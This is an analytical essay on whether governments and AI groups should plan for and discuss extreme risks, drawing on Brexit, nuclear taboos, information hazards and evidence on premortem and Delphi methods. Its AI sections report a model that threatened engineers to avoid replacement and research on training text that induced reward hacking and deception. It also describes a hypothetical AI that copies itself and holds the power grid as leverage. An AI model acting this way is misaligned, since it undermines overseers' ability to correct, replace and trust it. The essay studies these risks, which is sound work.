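Two weeks after the vote, Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that ministers had discussed before the campaign whether to plan for a vote to leave, and had decided against it (transcript in *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016*, 2016). If departments had written papers on the consequences of leaving and the papers had leaked, he said, people would have seen them as an unfair intervention in the campaign. He added that nobody could plan properly until other European governments had made their positions known.

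Crispin Blunt, the committee's chairman, replied that civil servants prepare for a possible change of government at every general election and that this work never leaks. The Foreign Office's most senior official, Simon McDonald, thought the comparison failed because a referendum would not change the government. Within three weeks of the vote, though, the prime minister had announced his resignation and his party was choosing a successor.

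In *Equipping the Government for Brexit*, published on July 20, the committee concluded that the government's decision not to prepare for Brexit "amounted to gross negligence" and had made the uncertainty after the vote worse (May, 2016, *UK Government 'negligent' for not preparing for Brexit, MPs say*). A joint committee of both houses also criticised the government for leaving the security consequences of a Leave vote out of its defence review, and said that this put political interests above national security, Civil Service World reported.

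The clearest consequence was lost time. Oliver Letwin, the minister who led the preparations after the vote, described them in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016). His officials had until September 9 to build a team, collect facts about trade barriers in each industry, and write papers setting out the options on subjects such as policing and science funding. They also had to find trade negotiators, whom Britain lacked because the EU had negotiated on its behalf. Much of this work could have been done in the spring. Letwin argued that nobody could have imposed a finished plan on a new prime minister, but his papers made no recommendations.

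The effect of the delay is harder to judge. Hammond blamed the uncertainty on the need to negotiate with 27 other governments, and some of it would certainly have existed however well Britain had prepared. The financial plan offers a rough comparison. Letwin told the committee that officials had anticipated the market turmoil, carried out their plan and restored stability. He was defending his own government, and markets might have recovered without help, but ministers had at least shown they could prepare for a Leave vote without appearing to endorse one.

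Leaving the EU was not a taboo subject. Hammond and his colleagues had spent months warning voters about it, and the government had published papers on the legal process for leaving and on alternatives to membership. Ministers discussed the outcome as a reason to vote against it, but would not work out what they would do if it happened. Their concern about leaks was partly reasonable, because voters should be able to trust that civil servants aren't campaigning.

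Dunton (2016), in *Brexit*, quotes another committee chairman, Bernard Jenkin, arguing that the civil service should be free to make whatever preparations it considers necessary. If officials routinely prepared for both results of every referendum, a leaked paper would reveal very little about what ministers expected.

In 2017 the Foreign Affairs Committee found no evidence that the new government was seriously planning for the possibility of leaving the EU without an agreement, even though ministers had threatened to walk away from a bad one. Regulation Tomorrow (2017) quotes the committee's warning that repeating the earlier mistake would be "a serious dereliction of duty".

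### New names for the AI institutes

Changes at the government institutes that test AI raise a similar suspicion. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not on freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre would evaluate "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

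WIRED reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US institute, had sent its research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". In the agreement, NIST also asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

These changes show what the two governments wanted to be associated with, but a new name is weak evidence that anyone has stopped studying a danger. Britain's institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research five months after it was renamed, and has since tested whether Anthropic's models would undermine safety research. The US AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. Unlike Russell with his amendment, neither government threatened anyone's pay.

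The word "demonstrable" could matter more than the change of name. Officials can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack by watching it carry one out in a test. They can't demonstrate in the same way that a future system would escape human control, because only the disaster itself would fully demonstrate it. If the American centre reads the word strictly, it could neglect that danger without anyone deciding to. If it accepts partial evidence, such as a model disabling its monitoring in an experiment, the word excludes much less.

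### Governments that have looked at extreme cases

Other official work shows that governments can examine frightening AI futures without a scandal. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on national security scenarios involving AI. Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. One describes capable AI agents that behave unpredictably, and another a world in which AI disappoints.

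Publishing a set of scenarios like the British one may prevent the Senate's mistake of treating study as intent. Russell could present a single study of surrender as a sign that the government meant to surrender, but nobody could sensibly accuse a government of intending to bring about five incompatible futures at once. A weakness of the format is that officials can describe a future vividly without deciding who would do what if it arrived.

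### Pledges of permanent human control

In late 2026, leaders began to promise that humans would always control AI. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree to this. His office said in a statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

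The American and Chinese pledges are less clear. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that, according to China's account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

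"Humans must always control AI" can mean at least two things. It can be a rule against handing control to AI or a forecast that humans will not lose control. A government can accept the rule and still plan for a loss of control, just as a country can ban nerve gas and still train ambulance crews to treat people exposed to it. Such planning conflicts only with the forecast, because planners have to assume that humans might lose control.

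A pledge understood as a rule could make planning easier. Officials who want to know whether humans are still in control have to define what losing control would look like, how to detect it and who should be told. Burnham's proposal already includes disclosure of incidents, which would make little sense if the government thought incidents were impossible. A minister could also defend an exercise on runaway AI as part of keeping the pledge.

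Politicians could mistake the rule for a forecast. In 1958, the press secretary answered a question about research with a statement of resolve by telling senators that Eisenhower would never spend money on a surrender study. An official in London who proposed a plan for an AI system that nobody could shut down might likewise be told that the prime minister had ruled that out. Hammond's worry about leaks would also apply, since a newspaper could present the plan as proof that the government didn't believe its own pledge. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the British and Chinese pledges are only weeks old.

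The most sensitive part of such a plan would be close to what Russell banned. Suppose an AI system had copied itself widely and controlled part of the power grid, and any attempt to remove it would cause blackouts in hospitals. The government might have to choose between attacking the system at once, isolating it slowly, and leaving it alone for a while in return for electricity. Kecskemeti's point about bargaining would apply, because the government's position would weaken as it depended more on what the system controlled. Someone should probably work out in advance when delay becomes more dangerous than blackouts. Russell's law would probably not forbid American officials to do this, since it covers surrender only to a "foreign power", but a pledge of permanent control could make them reluctant to be named in the work.

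### Plans for losing control

Published official measures deal mainly with finding out that something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must assess the risk of losing control of their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The US AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to the government's existing instructions for responding to cyberattacks. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios.

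These measures would help officials learn of an emergency. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission respond to one by requiring a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power is useful while the company still controls every copy, but it would do little about a model that people had already downloaded, or one that had copied itself onto computers without the owners' knowledge.

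A fuller plan would have to specify who can order a data centre to shut down, how quickly, and on how much evidence. It would also have to identify which hospitals, banks and power companies could keep working without AI, and how officials would communicate if they no longer trusted their own networks. Part of the plan would have to be secret, because an attacker or a misaligned system could use the details. Governments may therefore hold better plans than they have published, as they do for nuclear accidents and terrorism. A parliamentary committee could find out by asking to see the plan in private, and asking in public only whether one exists and when officials last rehearsed it.

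## When is it right to leave a possibility undiscussed?

The simplest reason to leave a possibility undiscussed is to keep an emergency plan from attackers. People also defend silence by arguing that talking about an outcome can bring it about, that a taboo can stop people from doing something terrible, and that some things lose their value when people weigh them against others.

People who want to close a topic may be asking for different things. An AI company could refuse to hand control of society to an AI, refuse to argue that anyone should, refuse to publish research on the subject, or refuse to analyse it even in private. It can make any of these refusals without the others. For example, a company that would never hand over control still has a reason to study how it might lose control by accident, and it might publish none of that research. Most arguments for silence support one of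 these refusals much more than the others.

### Information that helps attackers

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. One part of the catalogue sorts these hazards by what passes from one person to another.

| Class | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Someone obtains specific data they can use. | The genetic sequence of a lethal virus |
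| Idea hazard | A general idea is enough, even without details. | The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb |
| Attention hazard | Discussion points to the most potent of many known dangers. | Defenders who worry mostly about viruses show an attacker what to try. |
| Template hazard | People copy an example, sometimes without noticing. | A bad role model |
| Signalling hazard | Discussing a subject affects what others think of the speaker. | Good scientists avoid a field that attracts cranks. |
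| Evocation hazard | Vivid wording provokes a reaction that a dry account would not. | A loving description of a wine tempts a recovering alcoholic. |

A second part sorts hazards by the harm they do, such as strengthening an enemy, weakening a useful social norm or embarrassing someone. The attention hazard matters most for risk scenarios, because repeating an idea can be dangerous even if it is already public.

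Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards is so broad that almost any awkward fact fits in it. It leaves out false information, and it doesn't estimate how common or serious each harm is or compare it with the benefits of knowing. Calling a scenario an information hazard is therefore not enough to justify silence. Bostrom writes that the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Secrecy has often served the people who control the secrets, and suppression can backfire, as when the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, made it a bestseller.

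Even when the danger is real, it counts much more heavily against publishing than against private analysis. Suppose that publishing a study would raise the chance of an attack by Δ, that the attack would kill L people, and that a private copy would leak with probability q. The expected deaths are then

private study: q × Δ × L

publication: Δ × L

In an invented example, L is one million, Δ is 0.1% and q is 5%. The private study causes 50 deaths in expectation, so it is worth doing if it would help defenders save more than 50 lives. Publishing it causes another 950 deaths in expectation, so publication would have to save at least 950 more people than the private study does.

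Sometimes even private analysis is a mistake. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. If no defence against such a recipe were possible, finding it would help only an attacker, and scientists would be right not to look. But most of the disputed AI scenarios are different. A legislator could learn a lot from an estimate of how likely people are to hand control to AI, while an attacker would learn little.

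Withholding details also makes a danger harder to believe in. Nielsen points out that sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed, plausible account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, but people who could write one are wisely reluctant to share it. A company that has such an account could show it to a few trusted sceptics, who could say publicly whether it persuaded them.

Privacy can also improve a discussion. Bostrom cites a study that found members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once they knew that transcripts of their meetings would become public. This is a good argument for letting a safety team talk off the record, but it doesn't support stopping the conversation.

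### Predictions that help themselves come true

People often behave according to what they expect others to do. They have less reason to stay honest if they think everyone else takes bribes, so a confident prediction of corruption can help to cause it. Predicting handover could have the same effect if enough engineers came to believe that resistance was pointless. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that people who build AI feel helpless, and that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they don't think they can stop on their own.

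Calling an outcome inevitable doesn't always help bring it about. In the 1950s, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, accepted "the ultimate inevitability" that small nuclear weapons would become conventional ones. Senior military officers made similar predictions, and all of them were wrong. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Nielsen argues that a strong enough case that AI will cause a catastrophe would probably change people's behaviour and so avert it. The danger seems to lie in calling an outcome inevitable. People can stop doing that and still discuss the outcome, and someone has to analyse it to show that it is avoidable.

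Talk of a rival's progress can also start a race. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, may have intensified the race it described. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the essay's influence. People who join a race can also stop examining their reasons for it. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, which was a reasonable fear at the time but turned out to be unfounded. Bostrom notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later thought he had been right to join but should have reconsidered once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. A group that worries about provoking a race should be careful with public claims about its rivals and keep checking privately whether those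 claims are true.

### Do warnings about AI make AI worse?

A newer version of the argument is that safety researchers could cause AI models to misbehave by writing about AI misbehavior. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, some of it about machines that deceive or attack people. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model might learn from such writing that powerful AI systems have bad goals, and then act accordingly.

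Writing about a possible AI behaviour appears to have helped cause it in at least one case. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, which describes an early version that sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI. The company thought the model had probably picked this up from transcripts that its own researchers had published. Extra training mostly removed the behaviour.

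Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the idea at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while violating its intent, for example by tampering with the test. The team trained models on invented documents that said either that Claude often reward hacks or that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples to copy. In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. One of the smaller models showed no increase. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the worst effects, including deception, though traces of milder ones remained. The documents totalled up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), all about one model's behaviour, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a single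 essay.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most writing about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The team then tested each model on thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. Some of the scenarios resembled situations in the invented documents, and others did not.

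| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding millions of documents about misaligned AI to its training data made the model only slightly worse, and only in situations like those in the documents. After post-training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, though some models that received such documents late in training stayed worse.

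The filtering result is better evidence for the worry, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the improvement can't be credited to removing warnings alone. The largest effect came from adding good examples. Many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the most successful training text discussed misalignment openly. The experiment's main weaknesses are that the models only had to choose between two answers and that the team had the resources for only one training run for each.

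Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own products. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were going to replace it, and Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically, in *Teaching Claude Why*, that the company's safety training had covered conversations but not tasks in which the model acts on its own, and that in those tasks the model fell back on expectations it had probably learned from science fiction. On this account, the stories did harm because of a gap in training that the developer could close. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas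 nearly eliminated misaligned behaviour in a set of similar tests.

Training documents can also change what a model says it believes without changing much else. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that learned from documents to maintain, even in a debate, that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. This belief was meant to keep the model from becoming more broadly misaligned once it learned to reward hack, but it did not.

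In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, defends continuing to publish such stories. It argues that one more adds very little to the training text, and that if the self-fulfilling effect proved serious, companies should clean their data instead of asking everyone to stop talking. This argument is convincing for familiar scenarios but less so for a new one, since a model may have read nothing else on the subject. *Consider keeping your threat models private* therefore recommends withholding only threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic.

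Descriptions of how developers catch misbehaving models also deserve more care. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that a model without such descriptions would have to work out for itself how to evade detection, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

Publishing also has benefits that these experiments don't measure. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the blackmail test was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Anthropic now adds a machine-readable marker to the transcripts it publishes so developers can leave them out of future training data. If developers respect the marker, people can read about a danger without most models being trained on it.

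### The taboo on nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence, the fear of retaliation, only partly explains this, because American leaders also held back when their enemy could not retaliate in kind. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines four occasions on which they considered using the bomb: against Japan in 1945, the only one of the four in which they used it, and in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces the taboo to protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons. The US government resisted the taboo for years to keep the option of using the bomb.

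Tannenwald thinks a taboo can protect people because they stop treating the act as an option. Someone who weighs each case separately may eventually find one that seems to justify the act, and with nuclear weapons a single mistake could be disastrous. The same reasoning could apply to handover to AI. A society might never be able to reverse the decision, and an AI could argue for it very persuasively, so a firm rule against it may be safer than repeated open-minded reconsideration.

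Survey experiments raise doubts about how strong the nuclear taboo is among the public. In a study published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran. A majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. An earlier experiment they ran with Daryl Press found that people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended largely on how well the weapons would work. These results fit the research on protected values, in which people often gave up an absolute rule when they faced a hard case. But approving an imaginary strike has no real consequences, and the respondents were not the officials who would have to order one. Tannenwald's argument is largely about leaders, though she also concludes in *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*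 (2021) that the taboo is weak in Pakistan and at risk in India.

The nuclear taboo, however strong it is, forbids using nuclear weapons first but has never forbidden studying them. American officials drew up detailed plans for nuclear war throughout the Cold War, while the taboo was growing. This planning may have weakened the taboo somewhat, and luck may have helped prevent a nuclear war. Still, decades of planning did not lead to use, which is some evidence that people can study an act closely and keep refusing to do it. Publicly advocating an act is more dangerous to a taboo than studying it, because people who hear respectable leaders recommend the act may conclude that the rule no longer holds.

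### Friendship and money

The last argument for silence is that weighing some things damages them, even if nobody acts on the result. Joseph Raz developed it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incommensurable, in Raz's sense, if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Suppose someone can't rank a career in teaching against a career in carpentry. If the two were equal, an extra $100 a year for the teacher would make teaching the better choice. It usually doesn't, which suggests that no common scale applies.

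Friendship and money are a special case, because refusing to compare them is part of being a friend. Imagine that a stranger offers Anna $50,000 never to see her oldest friend again. If Anna is a good friend, she finds the offer insulting, rather than declining it because she calculates that the friendship is worth $60,000. In Raz's view, someone who did calculate would lack something that friendship requires, however high a price she arrived at. Raz called such cases constitutive incommensurabilities. Bostrom's catalogue includes a related class, the belief-constituted value hazard, for cases where a person's well-being partly consists in not knowing or attending to something.

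One objection to Raz's argument is that people give up time with friends for money whenever they move to another city for a better job. Raz answers that moving for work does not have the same meaning as selling a friendship, even if the friends end up seeing each other just as rarely. On his account, a particular kind of exchange is forbidden, and so is trying to work out a price for it. The outrage in the experiments on contemplation fits this view, but it can't show that the people who felt it were right.

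People can estimate how likely they are to lose self-government without putting a price on it. Someone could argue that citizens who ask how much economic growth would compensate them for that loss have already stopped behaving like citizens. This is a serious reason not to bargain over self-government, but it doesn't count against forecasting. A couple who buy life insurance have to think about the chance that one of them will die young, and they don't love each other less for it. The argument also applies mainly to people inside the relationship, so a sociologist can study why friendships break up over money without betraying a friend.

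Officials sometimes can't avoid weighing lives against money. A health service with a fixed budget gives up some lives whether or not anyone compares the options, so refusing to compare them only hides the choice.

### A test before closing a topic

Before a group closes a topic, it could answer six questions in writing.

1. **What exactly would members refuse to do?** A reason not to do something, or not to recommend it, is not automatically a reason to avoid publishing on it or analysing it.
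2. **How would the harm happen?** The group should name who would do the harm and what they would learn from the discussion. "Someone could misuse this" is too vague.
3. **Would a smaller restriction work?** The group might cut the technical details, meet in private, keep the text out of training data, or estimate a probability without discussing a price.
4. **What would people lack if the possibility came true and nobody had studied it?** Surrender planners in 1958 could have answered this easily.
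5. **Does someone who gains nothing from the silence agree?** Executives should not be the only judges of whether a scenario about executives is too dangerous to discuss.
6. **Where will the group record the decision, and when will it review it?** Without a record, outsiders can't tell a considered decision from a taboo.

A guide to evading a particular company's monitoring probably wouldn't justify closing the whole topic. It would fail the third question, because the company could withhold the guide and keep studying the weakness. Handover would fail the same question, because people can stop calling it inevitable and still analyse it. A search for a cheap, unstoppable weapon could pass all six questions. The group would then be right to stop even private work on it, and should keep a record that omits the method.

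## Do structured discussion methods work?

Consultants, armies and intelligence agencies have invented many procedures for structuring group discussion. Several have measurable effects, such as helping groups list more risks or making teams less confident. There is much less evidence that they improve decisions, and almost nobody has tested them on subjects that people are penalised for raising.

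### What researchers measure

Some researchers judge a discussion method by counting the ideas a group produces, with or without rating their quality. Others ask participants how confident they are or whether they liked the session, or compare a decision with a known outcome. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and participants may like a session because nobody said anything awkward.

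Confidence is the easiest measure to misread. People are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, so lowering their confidence helps only if it was too high. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared error. If a plan's true chance of success is t and a team puts it at c, the avoidable part of the team's error is on average

(c − t)²

Suppose t is 60%. A team that drops from 90% to 70% after an exercise reduces its squared error from 0.09 to 0.01, while a team that drops from 50% to 30% increases it from 0.01 to 0.09. Both teams lost 20 points of confidence, so a researcher who measured only the drop would count the two exercises as equally successful.

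### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a group assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein describes the usual steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader briefs the team, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, especially ones they would normally think too impolite to mention. They read these out one at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

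Klein's examples involve people who had kept quiet about something they knew. In a session on software for military planners, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. At one company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. These are an advocate's anecdotes, but the second resembles the kind of remark about leaders that a risk team might avoid.

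For evidence, Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". People who recommend premortems often repeat the figure. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study actually gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so they couldn't have shown that people identified more of them correctly, and the extra reasons could all have been trivial.

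Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole procedure in 2010. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five approaches. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment could not measure whether the students became better calibrated. Their confidence may have recovered because they had improved the plan, or only because they felt better after writing down some fixes.

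Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and working in a group made no significant difference. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

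There is better evidence about the quality of ideas. Collins describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, who divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics then scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested more useful changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check whether teams had spotted the rare, serious problems that the project's planners had missed. The premortem teams did better at this too. The result is impressive, but the task didn't require participants to raise risks that would accuse anyone in the room.

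*Improving Planning*, a master's thesis by Peabody (2017), tested what teams did after a premortem. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the army's standard way of evaluating a plan. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach, without taking longer. The premortem's advantage over simply asking people to think of the worst case was less consistent. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions in an experiment with 72 participants, but the premortem produced more reasons in another with 82. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any instruction to look for problems.

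A premortem can also distort what people look for. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with a total of 2,345 participants. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed the reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified result, or skipped the exercise. Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. Those who imagined failure were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

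If groups react in the same way, an AI company that imagines a catastrophe might produce a long list of reckless rivals, slow regulators and foreign hackers, but say little about its own decisions. The list could be accurate and still omit the unwelcome scenarios. Gandhi studied individuals with small personal goals, so applying the findings to a company is speculative, but the possibility is a good reason to read the list as well as count its items.

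Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe the political risks of using premortems in government. News of a premortem could reach the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy, and participants could use the exercise to dilute or delay the strategy. Hammond feared a similar leak before the Brexit referendum. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This secrecy makes frank discussion easier, but outsiders cannot learn whether the discussion changed anything.

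### Assigned and sincere dissent

A group can also appoint people to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one side presents a plan and the other attacks it. In dialectical inquiry, the second side also has to build a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the group debates the two before choosing. A devil's advocate reviewing a company's safety case might say that its tests are too easy. Under dialectical inquiry, the critics would have to assume that the model can recognise when it is being tested, then work out what the company should do.

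In a 1986 laboratory study, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with an ordinary search for consensus. Groups used one of the three approaches to work on a business strategy problem. Expert judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of groups using either structured method above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy but did not lead to better recommendations. The consensus groups were happier, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to go on working together, so participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of their recommendations.

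These measures may be less independent than they look. If members don't accept a decision, they may carry it out badly, and a risk team that resents its critics may stop inviting them. The study didn't measure these effects because it ended before anyone had to act on a decision.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared the effect on a group of a person who sincerely held a minority view with the effects of three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced any of the advocates. Even an advocate known to believe the argument was less effective, so assigning the role seems to have weakened the challenge, perhaps because listeners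 can treat an assigned objection as a formality.

When a manager assigns someone to dissent on a taboo subject, the assignment may protect the speaker from outrage, but it also lets everyone else discount what the speaker says. A sincere dissenter is more useful to the group but takes a much bigger personal risk. Nemeth and colleagues did not study a setting where dissent could damage a career, so their results can't show which effect would matter more there.

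### Anonymous experts

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. They then read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. They can't defer to a famous colleague because they don't know which answer is the colleague's. After two or more rounds, the organisers report the final distribution of answers.

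In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues applied the method to 24 AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In the later rounds, they saw anonymized comments and charts of the group's answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Many of them also signed the paper, which made their participation public but not their answers.

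A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the averages fell to about 12% and 11%. The experts agreed closely on who was extremely vulnerable to the risks, but much less on who was moderately vulnerable.

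The method can't make these forecasts accurate. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are specialists with no forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of earlier experiments found that Delphi groups were mostly more accurate than groups that simply talked, and than the average of their members' first answers. But those experiments mostly used questions with answers that someone could look up.

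Anonymity also doesn't affect which questions are asked. Saeri and colleagues took their list from an existing catalogue, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. The risk of a company's leaders using AI to seize power would fall under "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", together with ordinary economic inequality, so a high rating for that category could reflect concern about either. The closest category to handover is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI. Experts could say how much harm this would do by 2030, but they had no place on the form to say how likely a full handover is in the longer run, or whether it might be good.

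Even a risk on the list can be missing from the main results. One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, and 48 of the experts said they knew the subject. But none of the ten types of harm on the scale could happen to an AI. The organisers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it as appropriate, and several replied that their rating reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their charts, put them in a supplement and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. There is no sign that anyone found the topic offensive. The organisers had built the scale for harm to people, so even a frank, anonymous expert had no good way to use it for anything else.

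Only nine of the experts who named an employer worked for a leading AI company. If employees of those companies know of dangers that nobody discusses in public, this panel was unlikely to reveal them.

### Working with an opponent

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that a Delphi study only exposes. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say in advance how the result would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has already tried this on AI risk in structured debates it held after its 2022 tournament.

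*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on 22 participants who had very different views of the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse). The concerned participants were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates.

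| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The estimates hardly converged. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point on average.

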